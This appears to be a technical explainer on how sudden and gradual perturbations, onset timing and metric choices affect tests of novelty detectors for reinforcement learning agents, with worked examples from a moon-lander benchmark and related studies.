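# Sudden and gradual perturbations in tests of novelty detection for reinforcement learning agents

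## What a perturbation test measures

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. The agent can work well under conditions like those in its training, but there is little guarantee that it will work under others. Researchers therefore pair agents with detectors, separate programs that monitor a running agent and raise an alarm when conditions stop resembling those in training. A perturbation test checks such a detector. The tester deliberately changes something, such as a sensor, an engine or the physics, at an exactly known time and records whether and when the detector raises an alarm.

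*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a public set of tests for detectors, gives a simulated moon lander a fault either suddenly or gradually. In both versions, the lander flies normally for the first third of a 500-step run. In the sudden version, the simulator then starts multiplying every change in the lander's state by a constant, as if the craft had lost mass or its engines had gained power. At a severity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, the constant is 2.2. In the gradual version, the multiplier starts at 1 and climbs evenly for 200 steps. The same formula sets its final value, so at equal severity both landers end up with the same fault.

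A sudden perturbation, or step change, reaches full strength at its onset, the time step at which it begins, and stays there. A gradual one, or ramp, builds to full strength, here over 200 steps. Ten steps into a ramp of severity 0.8, the multiplier is only 1.06 and the lander still flies almost as before. A detector that catches a step change quickly may take far longer to catch a ramp, and a test containing only step changes won't reveal this delay.

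### The agent and its loop

The lander comes from Gymnasium, an open library of practice environments. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page lists eight numbers in each observation: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, the speed of rotation, and one for each leg showing whether it touches the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The policy, which is the rule that picks an action for each observation, is a neural network that Mittag and colleagues trained for 210,000 steps and then froze. It averages about 230 points a flight, above Gymnasium's threshold of 200 for a solution.

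In each time step, the agent observes and acts, and the simulator then moves the lander. An episode is one flight, which ends when the lander crashes, leaves the screen, comes to rest or reaches the limit of 500 steps.

In reinforcement learning, each observation depends partly on the agent's earlier actions. If the policy fires a side engine, the lander tilts, the next observation includes the tilt, and the policy's next action depends on it. An image classifier's labels don't affect which image it receives next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. "Out-of-distribution" means "unlike the training conditions", and the paper applies the term to the agent's interaction with its environment in reinforcement learning, but to the data elsewhere in machine learning.

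The loop makes a test harder to interpret. A modest engine fault can carry the lander into states that never occurred in training flights, and a detector may then respond to those states rather than to the fault itself. This happened when Mittag and colleagues caused the lander's engine control to stick. The detector that best separated faulty from normal flight measured only how common the lander's current state was. They warn against interpreting this result as a diagnosis of the actuator.

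A policy outputs an action for any eight numbers, and nothing in that output marks the cases where training no longer applies. An alarm lets the surrounding system defer to a person, stop, or hand control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, note that mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of others can change after deployment, and that designers can't anticipate every change. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats encounters with such changes as inevitable for robots in the real world and argues for monitors that give early signs of failure. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a missed fault may let a dangerous operation continue, but that false alarms cause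 needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the warnings.

### The test, in order

The tester first runs the frozen policy in the unaltered simulator and saves the observations and actions. These recordings of normal behaviour are the reference data, and the detector compares all later data with them. OOD-RL-Bench uses thirty recorded flights, whereas Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 runs for each of their environments.

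Next, the tester fits the detector by estimating what it needs, such as an average or a predictive model, from the reference data. The detector then outputs an anomaly score at every time step, with higher scores for steps that look less like training.

To turn scores into alarms, the tester has to choose a threshold. This choice should be based only on normal runs, preferably ones not used to fit the detector, because a detector tends to score its own fitting data too low. In their follow-up study, which covers six environments and fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues used four separate sets of clean runs for each policy: 30 for fitting, 20 for learning how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for the test itself. For most detectors, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about one normal step in twenty scores above it.

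OOD-RL-Bench simulates a faulty sensor by editing the recording of a normal flight. It applies engine faults during a live flight, because an engine fault changes how the lander moves and how the policy reacts, and editing a recording can't reproduce those changes. Five of the benchmark's nine perturbations are edits to recordings, and four are applied live.

The tester must also choose how strong to make the change. Danesh and Fern avoided perturbations that make the agent crash soon after onset, because a crash is trivial to detect and the detector is meant to give a warning before one. Their lander's average reward fell from 213.5 in normal flight to between 81 and 186, depending on the perturbation.

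Finally, the detector scores every step of the perturbed run, and the tester records each step whose score passes the threshold. OOD-RL-Bench also scores a clean twin, a run with the same random seed and no fault. With live faults, the two runs can diverge after onset. At step 300, for example, the faulty lander might still be trying to reach the pad while its twin is already on it. The comparison therefore covers all the effects of the fault, including the policy's reactions.

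### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors measure how far the current state lies from the normal ones. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is $(x_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$. Here $x_t$ is the current state, $\mu$ is the average normal state, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of state variables varies together. Suppose that in normal flights a lander falls fast only when it is high up. If it is low and falling fast, it gets a high score, even though neither its height nor its speed is unusual on its own. These detectors can miss faults that leave every state plausible. For example, if a sensor reports where the lander was five steps ago, the reported position is still a normal one.

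**Prediction error.** Other detectors learn a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and use the prediction error as the score. An engine fault can raise this score while the lander is still in an ordinary position, because the lander has moved further than the command should have moved it. One such detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), uses several neural networks, each of which samples several guesses at the next state. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest guess, so the score stays low if any guess was close. Danesh and Fern also tried predicting 10 and 20 steps ahead. They treat this number of steps, the prediction horizon, as the minimum time the detector needs to respond.

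Detectors based on a distance or a prediction error usually score each time step separately. An accumulating rule instead keeps a running total of small excesses, so a long series of slightly odd steps can count as much as one very odd step. The rule can add up excesses in a sensor reading or in another detector's score; Danesh and Fern used prediction errors. The classic rule of this kind is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

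### CUSUM by hand

At each time step CUSUM updates its total like this:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k)$$

Here $g_t$ is the total after time step $t$, and it starts at zero. The monitored value at step $t$ is $e_t$, for instance a prediction error, and $v$ is its average in the reference data. The rule subtracts a fixed slack $k$ at every step to keep ordinary noise from accumulating. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative. Otherwise, the total could fall far below zero during a long quiet spell, and after a later fault it would have to climb back to zero before it could become positive.

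Suppose $v = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the alarm threshold for the total is 1, and a fault begins at step 4.

| Time step | $e_t$ | $e_t - v - k$ | $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 (onset) | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 (alarm) |

The high reading at step 2 raises the total slightly, and step 3 cancels the increase. After onset, successive excesses add to the total, which passes 1 at step 6. A rule that compared single readings with a threshold of 2.2 would have missed the fault. With a threshold of 1.8, it would have raised an alarm at onset, but the harmless reading at step 2 would have come within 0.1 of triggering a false alarm.

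Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the usual advice to set the slack, $k$, to half the shift one wants to detect, and notes that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Finding the delay for a step change or a ramp takes a separate calculation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets $k$ to half a standard deviation and the threshold to five, which gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms, or roughly one false alarm per 500-step flight. This figure assumes the readings are independent and normally distributed, which scores from a flying lander generally are not.

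### Ranking well and alarming late

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on an alarm threshold. OOD-RL-Bench takes its normal steps from the clean twin, at the same points in the episode as the perturbed ones.

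Detection delay is the number of steps from the perturbation's onset to the next alarm, so it depends on the alarm threshold. If no alarm comes, Mittag and colleagues record the delay as the number of steps from onset to the end of the episode, which is 334 for their lander.

The false alarm rate is how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed, usually given as a share of normal time steps. Danesh and Fern got rates on the order of 10% and judged them far too high for practical use. Papers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. For this, the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of the perturbed scores trigger an alarm, then measures the share of clean scores that also trigger one. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but nobody could set a threshold this way in deployment, where the fault hasn't happened yet.

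False alarms also distort the delay, because it is the time from onset to the first alarm, whether or not the fault caused that alarm. If one normal step in twenty passes the threshold, and those steps fall at random, a detector that didn't respond to the fault at all would still raise an alarm after about 20 steps on average. In real scores, those steps don't fall at random. In the follow-up study, CUSUM had a false alarm rate of 5%, like nearly all the other detectors, but took 182 steps on average to raise an alarm, probably because its false alarms come in long unbroken runs. False alarms therefore shorten some detectors' delays much more than others', and a short delay is hard to interpret without knowing how the same detector behaves on clean runs.

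A detector can have a high AUROC and a long delay. Suppose that, over the six steps starting at onset, the clean twin scores 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and the perturbed run scores 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 11. Every perturbed score is higher than every clean one, so the AUROC is 1. Now suppose one rough landing in the threshold runs scored 10, and the tester set the threshold there to avoid all false alarms. The alarm then comes at the sixth step, a delay of five steps. A threshold of 3 would have raised the alarm at onset without changing the AUROC.

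PEDM behaved similarly on the lander's step change. It had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, 0.927, but its average delay was 297 steps out of a possible 334. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to PEDM's threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal steps. Most scores from perturbed steps were higher than the clean scores from the same moment but still below that threshold. A detector built on summary statistics of the last few observations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps, so choosing by AUROC alone would favor PEDM even though its delay was eleven times as long.

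The average of 297 also doesn't show how many flights had no alarm. Over twenty flights, a detector that raised an alarm at step 10 on two flights and none on the other eighteen would average 302, and so would one that raised an alarm at step 302 on every flight. Only the share of flights without an alarm distinguishes these two very different detectors.

In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th-percentile threshold for PEDM instead, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. That average covers six environments and a different mix of perturbations, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the threshold. But the shorter delay does fit their explanation of the earlier 297-step delay.

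## Choosing when the perturbation starts

A tester can change the simulator before the agent's first step, at the same step of every run, at a random step, or between two episodes of a long series. The tester can also leave some runs unchanged. The choice of start time can shift a detector's AUROC by several tenths, and it determines whether a slow ramp has time to reach full strength.

### Perturbed from the first step

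In the simplest design, the perturbation is present from the start of the run. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three standard tasks and then ran them in altered copies. For a pole balancing on a cart, they set gravity, masses, pole length or force to between a tenth and ten times its normal value. For the video game Pong, they blurred the images or added noise. They tested detectors on the copies in which the agent failed. One detector measured how much several separately trained networks disagreed. With a pole four times the normal length, the disagreement passed the alarm threshold within the first few steps, while in the original task it almost never did.

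*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses a similar design with grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Trained agents play 300 episodes in an altered version of their environment, and every episode contains the novelty.

Starting the perturbation at the first step tests whether a detector can tell two environments apart. The detector can't use the time step to identify altered runs, because altered and normal runs both start at step one. But no normal period comes before the perturbation, so a tester can't check whether the detector would have raised an alarm without it, and a detector that compares recent steps with earlier ones from the same run has no normal steps to compare against. This design also models wear poorly, because wear develops in a machine that starts out working.

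### The same step in every run

Mittag and colleagues start every perturbation in OOD-RL-Bench at step 166 of 500, so each run has 166 normal steps and 334 perturbed ones. The 200-step ramp always finishes at step 366, leaving 134 steps at full strength. Delays from different runs are easy to compare because they all have the same maximum.

The weakness is that the time step alone separates perturbed steps from normal ones. Every perturbed step comes after every normal one, so a detector that ignored the lander and output the current time step as its score would get a perfect AUROC of 1. Real detectors' scores can also drift over an episode, because a lander near the ground late in a flight moves differently from one high up at the start, whether or not anything is broken.

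Researchers who work on recorded sensor data ran into the same problem earlier. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls it "run-to-failure bias". Many real machines run until they break, so many anomalies in popular datasets from Yahoo and NASA lie near the end of the recording, and an algorithm that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) instead calls it "nominal-to-anomaly bias" and adds that some of it may be intrinsic, since systems go from working to failing more often than the reverse.

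If the perturbation always starts at the same step, some detectors score too high and others too low. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by taking unperturbed flights and labelling every step from 166 onward as perturbed. Nothing had happened at step 166, so a detector unaffected by time should score about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly similar stretches of flight move apart, scored 0.812. Five of the other seven scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two scored below 0.5, one of them 0.376, because their outputs tended to fall as a normal flight went on.

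One possible correction is to subtract this no-change result:

$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw AUROC} - \text{no-change AUROC} + 0.5$$

with the result clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The trouble is that AUROC has a ceiling. Even if Lyapunov divergence had separated faulty from normal steps perfectly, its adjusted score would have been 1 − 0.812 + 0.5, or 0.688. Mittag and colleagues offer the adjusted figure as a diagnostic to print next to the raw one, and use a different control for their main results.

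### Comparing scores at the same time step

The clean twin is the better control because it supplies normal scores from the same steps as the perturbed ones. The clock outputs 166 to 499 in both runs, so it gets exactly 0.5.

Mittag and colleagues found that this control cut Lyapunov divergence's average score over the nine perturbations from 0.901 to 0.539. The average for PEDM, the best detector, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. With the control, Lyapunov divergence ranks seventh of eight detectors and is barely better than guessing, although the raw scores might have made it seem nearly interchangeable with PEDM.

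The control can still understate how well a detector separates faulty runs from clean ones if the detector's score has a strong time trend. It pools all the post-onset steps of a run, so the score at step 200 of a faulty run is also compared with the score at step 450 of a clean one. Suppose a detector's clean score equals the time step and a fault adds 10 to it. The faulty run then scores higher than its clean twin at every step, but the pooled AUROC is only about 0.53 because the trend is much larger than the difference between the runs. Comparing each step only with the same step in the twin would give 1.

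The control also does not correct for bias in the detection delay. If clean scores rise late in a flight, false alarms will cluster after step 166 and shorten the measured delay. An easy check is to count the steps from 166 to the first alarm on the clean twins too, and see whether alarms come sooner in the faulty runs.

A twin also requires a simulator that can replay the same episode with and without the fault, which a physical robot can't do.

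### Random onset

The usual alternative is to start the perturbation at a random time, as Danesh and Fern do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PEDM, draws the onset from the whole episode, so that over many runs about half of the steps are perturbed. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) also uses a random onset, but keeps it at least five steps away from either end of the episode.

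Danesh and Fern calculate an AUROC for each run and then average them. Within a run, all the normal steps come before the perturbed ones, so a detector that scores each step by elapsed time alone still gets an AUROC of 1, even when the perturbation starts at a different time in each run.

Pooling the steps from many runs helps a little. Let $u$ be the position in the episode, from 0 to 1. With a uniformly random onset, a share $u$ of the runs are already perturbed at position $u$. Perturbed steps therefore have density $2u$ and normal steps $2(1-u)$, and the clock's AUROC is

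$$\int_0^1 2u\,(2u-u^2)\,du = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

The bracket is the share of normal steps that come before $u$.

In Haider and colleagues' results, the same clue lowers the scores of real detectors. Their minor disturbances changed forces, masses or actions by about 1% and barely affected the agent's reward, so these runs are close to a no-change control, on which a detector should score about 0.5. On the cart and pole, four simple detectors based on how common a state is got between 0.23 and 0.27. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the cart making a short move into a stable position at the start of each episode and then staying there. The opening states are rare in the reference data, so they get high scores, but they are usually labelled "normal". For comparison, a score that only fell with time would get 1/6, or about 0.17. PEDM, whose score is a prediction error, stayed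 between 0.47 and 0.58 across the four tasks.

Uniform onset leaks information in a second way. If the fault must start by step 500, the chance that it starts on the next step, given that it hasn't started yet, rises from 1 in 500 at the beginning to 1 in 100 after 400 steps and 1 in 10 with ten steps left. A detector that grew more sensitive towards the end of the episode would gain an advantage from the design of the test.

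Starting the perturbation with the same probability at every step, for instance 1 in 250, makes the time step useless for predicting when the change will come. If the perturbation hasn't started yet, the chance that it will start within the next ten steps is about 4%, whether the episode is at step 10 or step 400. About 13% of 500-step episodes will end without a perturbation, and these serve as no-change controls.

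This removes the clue about the start, but a perturbation that has started stays on, so late steps are still perturbed more often than early ones. A detector can therefore still raise its pooled AUROC by giving later steps higher scores. To remove that clue as well, the tester can compute an AUROC from the scores at a single step, such as step 300, when some runs are perturbed and others are not, then do the same for other steps and average the results. This gives a same-time comparison without twins. It takes many runs, but it works on hardware.

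The table gives the AUROC of the clock under each arrangement, for episodes of equal length.

| Onset | Steps that the AUROC compares | AUROC of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Whole perturbed runs with whole normal runs | 0.5 |
| Fixed | Later with earlier steps of the same run | 1 |
| Random | Later with earlier steps of the same run | 1 |
| Uniformly random | All steps of all runs, pooled | 0.83 |
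| Probability 1/250 per step, 500 steps | All steps of all runs, pooled | 0.78 |
| Any | Perturbed with unperturbed runs at the same step | 0.5 |

Besides time, the sudden appearance of noise can also reveal a perturbation when a test adds noise to a clean sensor. Nasvytis and colleagues prevented this by training their agents with random noise already present. At onset, they changed only how each noise value depended on earlier ones, not the size of the noise. PEDM, which had done well on severe changes in physics, averaged 0.59 when this noise affected the agent's observations.

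### Ramps that run out of time

If the onset is random, a ramp can start too late to reach full strength. A step change doesn't have this problem because it is at full strength as soon as it starts.

If a perturbation is equally likely to start at any step of a 500-step episode and takes 200 steps to reach full strength, any ramp that starts after step 300 is still growing when the episode ends. This happens in 40% of episodes, a share equal to the ramp length divided by the episode length. In half of these unfinished episodes, or a fifth of the total, the perturbation never reaches half strength. Across all episodes, only 36% of the steps that the tester labels as perturbed are at full strength.

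A detector will do worse on the ramps even if it responds instantly to any given strength, because the ramps are weaker on average. The tester can't tell from the score whether the detector was slow or the perturbation was small. Nasvytis and colleagues' five-step margin is reasonable for their abrupt changes, but a 200-step ramp that starts five steps before the episode ends reaches only 2.5% of its full strength.

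Danesh and Fern's sensor drift may have a related problem. They describe noise whose size depends on the time step. If time steps are counted from the start of the run rather than from the onset of the drift, a late drift begins with a jump, and the test mixes a sudden change with a gradual one.

One fix is to draw the onset from a narrower window. If the onset falls between steps 50 and 250, every 200-step ramp is followed by at least 50 steps at full strength. But a narrower window also makes the onset easier to guess, so the same-time comparison matters more. Another fix is to let the onset vary and always run the same number of steps after it. This works only if the task lasts long enough, and a moon landing may not.

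### An unknown episode in a long series

SAIL-ON, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA on how agents cope with novelty, set the onset by game rather than by step. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes tournaments of 100 games of Monopoly, in which an independent evaluator introduced a novelty during one game and kept it for the rest of the tournament. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports an evaluation with at least 600 such tournaments. The developers knew nothing about the novelties, and the evaluators weren't told how the agent worked.

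It matters that developers don't know in which game the novelty starts, because they could build that knowledge into their agents. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), this game varies from tournament to tournament and developers don't know which it is. It stays within a narrow range, though, so they could still try to guess it.

*NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests built on the game Angry Birds, avoids the problem of late onsets by always following the normal tasks with 40 novel ones. Each trial begins with 1 to 40 normal tasks, so the onset is unpredictable, but the detector always has the same amount of time after it. The same arrangement would suit a perturbation that grows a little with each episode, the way a part wears from one flight to the next. In these trials, though, the novelty arrives all at once and its rules stay fixed.

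The length of the normal phase still affects the score. A NovPhy trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports the novelty after it appears and never before. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on 2% of normal tasks, independently. False alarms alone would make it fail 2% of trials with one normal task and 55% of trials with forty. Two testers who chose different onset ranges would therefore publish quite different detection rates for the same detector.

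*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines novelty as a sudden change. Its software, a modified grid world, swaps in the altered world at the start of an episode the user chooses. In its illustrated example, a door that used to open with a yellow key now needs a blue one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that the agent can't observe such a change directly and has to experience it. No detector could pick up the change to the door until the agent tries the yellow key. In another NovGrid change, lava becomes harmless, and an agent that has learned to avoid lava may never experience the change.

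So onset and first exposure can be far apart, and a delay counted from onset includes time when there was no evidence to detect. The same happens within an episode if a fault affects only one engine and the policy isn't firing it. A tester who logs the first step at which the perturbation altered something can report the delay from onset and the delay from that step, though only the delay from that step is a fair measure of the detector.

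### Alarms that never come

Every design has runs in which the detector never raises an alarm, and the tester has to assign those runs a delay. Suppose that episodes last 500 steps, the perturbation starts at step 166, and a detector raises an alarm 20 steps later in 70% of runs and never in the other 30%.

- If a miss counts as the steps left after onset, as in OOD-RL-Bench, the mean delay is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 334, about 114.
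- If a miss counts as the full episode length, the rule that Nasvytis and colleagues use, the mean is 164.
- If misses drop out of the average, as in *NovPhy*, the mean is 20.

No run had a delay close to 114 or 164. Both figures mostly reflect the length of the test. Doubling the episode to 1,000 steps, with the perturbation still starting a third of the way through, would raise the 114 to about 214 with no change in the detector.

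Random onset makes the first rule worse. If the onset comes ten steps before the end of a run, a miss is recorded as a delay of 10, which looks like an excellent result. Counting the full episode avoids this, but a miss can then count as a much longer delay than the latest possible detection. Counting the full episode can also reveal misses in the mean delay. In 200-step episodes with random onset, about 100 steps remain on average, so a mean delay well above 100 must come from misses. PEDM with a CUSUM rule had a mean delay of 200.0 on the simplest of Nasvytis and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it almost never raised an alarm.

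If the mean delay leaves out missed detections, an agent that rarely detects the change can rank above one that detects it far more often. In NovPhy's test with inverted gravity, an agent called Pig Shooter correctly detected the change in 1% of trials, with a mean delay of 2.5 tasks, while Datalab did so in 44% of trials, with a mean delay of 4.75 tasks.

The opposite distortion appears in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), which describes another Monopoly agent. The agent detected 73.8% of novelties, each in a single step, but its mean delay was 5.86 steps because the average included the lengths of the games in which it detected nothing. If that average covers all the novelties, each miss counted as a delay of about 20 steps on average.

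The typical delay in runs with an alarm is therefore best reported alongside the share of runs without one. A tester who wants a single figure can report the share of runs with an alarm within, say, 50 steps of onset, counting only runs that had at least 50 steps left at onset. For a ramp, that window has to be long enough for the perturbation to become large enough to be worth detecting.

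## Choosing how fast the perturbation grows

Hardware fails at different speeds. In robots that move by thrusters, a propeller may lose thrust slowly as marine life grows on it, or an actuator may fail suddenly and completely during a task (*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, 2026). A worn joint often keeps moving, but with less torque and a slower response (*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, 2026). To test a detector on faults like these, the tester needs a formula for the perturbation's strength at every time step.

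### Four formulas

Let $n$ be the number of steps since onset, $A$ the final strength, $L$ the ramp length and $r$ the drift rate. In the last column of the table, the tester adds random noise to a sensor, and the noise's standard deviation (its typical size) grows by $c$ per step. The values are for $A = 1$, $L = 200$ and $r = c = 0.005$.

| $n$ | Step change: $A$ | Ramp that levels off: $A\min(n/L,\,1)$ | Ramp without limit: $rn$ | Growing noise: range of 95% of errors |
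|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | ±0.49 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ±0.98 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ±1.96 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | ±2.94 |

The two ramps are identical for the first 200 steps, so they can't be distinguished in an episode that ends before then. Unlike the ramps, the noise keeps an average of zero while its spread grows, and even late in the run a single reading can be almost correct. A detector that tracks the sensor's average reading will miss the noise. It needs a score that rises with the spread, such as a squared prediction error.

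A ramp with no upper limit eventually reaches unrealistic values. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for simulators whose physics change over time. One function sets when a parameter changes, and another sets by how much. In the paper's worked example, the mass of a pole balancing on a cart rises by 0.1 at every step, which adds 50 over 500 steps. Danesh and Fern kept the masses they altered in the same task at or below 1. Almost any detector would eventually catch a ramp as large as the one in *NS-Gym*, unless the agent failed first.

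*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses the same toolkit but adds upper and lower bounds, so that gravity, for instance, cannot fall to zero. At each step there is a fixed chance of a small change to the physics, and the changes carry over from one episode to the next. The average drift rate is the chance of a change times its average size, but individual runs drift faster or slower.

### Two meanings of "gradual"

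Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, distinguish two kinds of slow change, or drift, in data streams, meaning data that keep arriving over time. In incremental drift, the conditions themselves change continuously. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist for a while, and the new ones produce a growing share of the data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates gradual drift with a news reader who picks real-estate stories more and more often as her interest in buying a flat grows.

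Cerqueira and colleagues create gradual drift by altering each data point with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1. As *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) points out, this probability itself drifts incrementally.

The choice between incremental and gradual drift can greatly affect a detector's results. In the moon lander task from OOD-RL-Bench, a fault of severity 0.8 multiplies every change in the lander's state by 2.2. If the transition lasts 200 steps, the multiplier halfway through an incremental drift is 1.6. Halfway through a gradual drift, each step has an equal chance of a multiplier of 2.2 or 1. The average is the same, but the gradual drift reaches full strength much sooner. By step 16 after onset, half of the gradual runs will have had at least one step with a multiplier of 2.2, while the incremental multiplier will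 have reached only 1.1. A detector that recognises 2.2 at once but can't detect 1.1 would do well on the gradual test and badly on the incremental one.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a drift "gradual" if the conditions never change by more than a set amount within a set period, and "incremental" if they always move away from the old state and towards the new one. They call the random mixture "probabilistic drift". By their definitions, a slow ramp is both gradual and incremental. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that some authors treat incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift. OOD-RL-Bench calls its ramp "gradual drift", though Cerqueira and colleagues would call it incremental.

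Readers have to check the formula to know what a test contained. For example, Cerqueira and colleagues found gradual drifts harder to detect than abrupt ones, but their gradual drifts were all random mixtures. They did not test incremental drift, so their result is weak evidence about ramps.

### How two benchmarks build a slow fault

The ramp in OOD-RL-Bench has the formula

$$m(n) = 1 + 1.5\,\sigma\,\min(n/200,\;1)$$

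where $m$ is the multiplier and $\sigma$ is the severity. At severity 0.8 the multiplier rises by 0.006 per step. The simulator writes each multiplied change back into the lander's state before the policy chooses its next action.

In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues kept the 200-step ramp for the lander and for Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. They used 400 steps for the video game Breakout, whose episodes are twice as long, so the ramp takes up about 60% of the time after onset in all three. They dropped the ramp for three simulated walking and running robots because strong versions made the simulation numerically unstable. The study therefore has no ramp results for these robots, whose joints most resemble real hardware.

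Mittag and colleagues describe the ramp as a model of wear, such as a loss of lubricant or a stiffening joint. A multiplier above 1 fits that description poorly. It makes the lander move further than it should at every step, even when it is just falling, whereas a worn actuator usually does less than commanded. To imitate lost torque, a tester could slowly lower the engine power instead. Danesh and Fern change the lander's engine power, but all at once.

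The slow fault in Danesh and Fern's tests is sensor drift. They add noise that grows with the time step to at most a fifth of the sensors, or one of the lander's eight. They list one drift size for each environment, from 0.00002 for three of the simulated robots to 0.005 for Acrobot.

It isn't clear what this number measures. For the lander, it is 0.0001. If that were the growth in the noise's standard deviation per step, the standard deviation would reach only 0.05 after 500 steps, a twentieth of that of the constant noise in another test. Yet the drift cut the lander's average reward from 213.5 to 129.3, while the constant noise cut it only to 185.8. Either the drift pushes the sensor consistently in one direction, or the number means something else. Anyone reproducing the drift should take the formula from the published code, *Anomalous RL Environments*.

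### Why a dynamics ramp has to run live

Editing the ramp into a recording of one normal flight can produce a physically impossible trajectory, although it would be much easier. Suppose the recorded lander sinks from a height of 1 by 0.01 per step and touches down after 100 steps. Multiplying each of those changes by the ramp of severity 0.8 makes the edited lander reach the ground at step 81 and puts it 0.3 below the surface by step 100. The recorded actions are also still those of a normal approach, even though the edited lander descends faster.

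No real flight would look like the edited recording. A live policy would observe the lander sinking too fast and would probably fire the main engine more. Early in a ramp, these corrections might keep the lander close to its usual path and make the fault harder to detect than in the edited recording. A detector could also get credit on the edited recording just for flagging a position underground.

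The same applies to a sensor ramp if the policy reads the sensor. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before passing them to the policy, so a drifting sensor can change the agent's actions. OOD-RL-Bench adds sensor faults to finished recordings, in which the policy acted on correct readings. Adding faults afterward is realistic only if the fault occurs between the sensor and the detector and the policy gets its data another way.

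### Making a step and a ramp comparable

A detector may do worse on a ramp than on a step change partly because the ramp is a weaker perturbation, as well as because it grows slowly. There are at least three ways to make the ramp and the step equally strong, and each gives a different test.

**Equal final strength.** OOD-RL-Bench uses the same end point for both. This makes sense if the question is whether a detector would find the same broken part when it wears out instead of snapping. But the ramp delivers less in total. Over the 334 steps after onset, a step change of strength 1 adds up to 334. The ramp averages about half strength for its first 200 steps, which contributes 100, and then runs at full strength for 134 more. Its total is 234, or about 70% of the step's. In general the share is

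$$1 - \frac{L}{2N}$$

for a ramp of $L$ steps and $N$ steps after onset, as long as the ramp finishes. The gap is widest at the start: over the first 100 steps, the ramp delivers only a quarter as much.

**Equal accumulated strength.** The tester can remove that gap by weakening the step change to 70% of its strength. At severity 0.8, this lowers the multiplier's excess over 1 from 1.2 to 0.84, which corresponds to a severity of 0.56. Strengthening the ramp instead would require a final multiplier of about 2.7, which exceeds the benchmark's maximum of 2.5. The match holds for only one run length. With 667 steps after onset, the same ramp would deliver 85% of the original step change's total. Matching totals also treats 100 steps at half strength as equivalent to 50 steps at full strength. This is doubtful because a lander might cope with a multiplier of 1.6 for a whole flight but crash at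 2.2.

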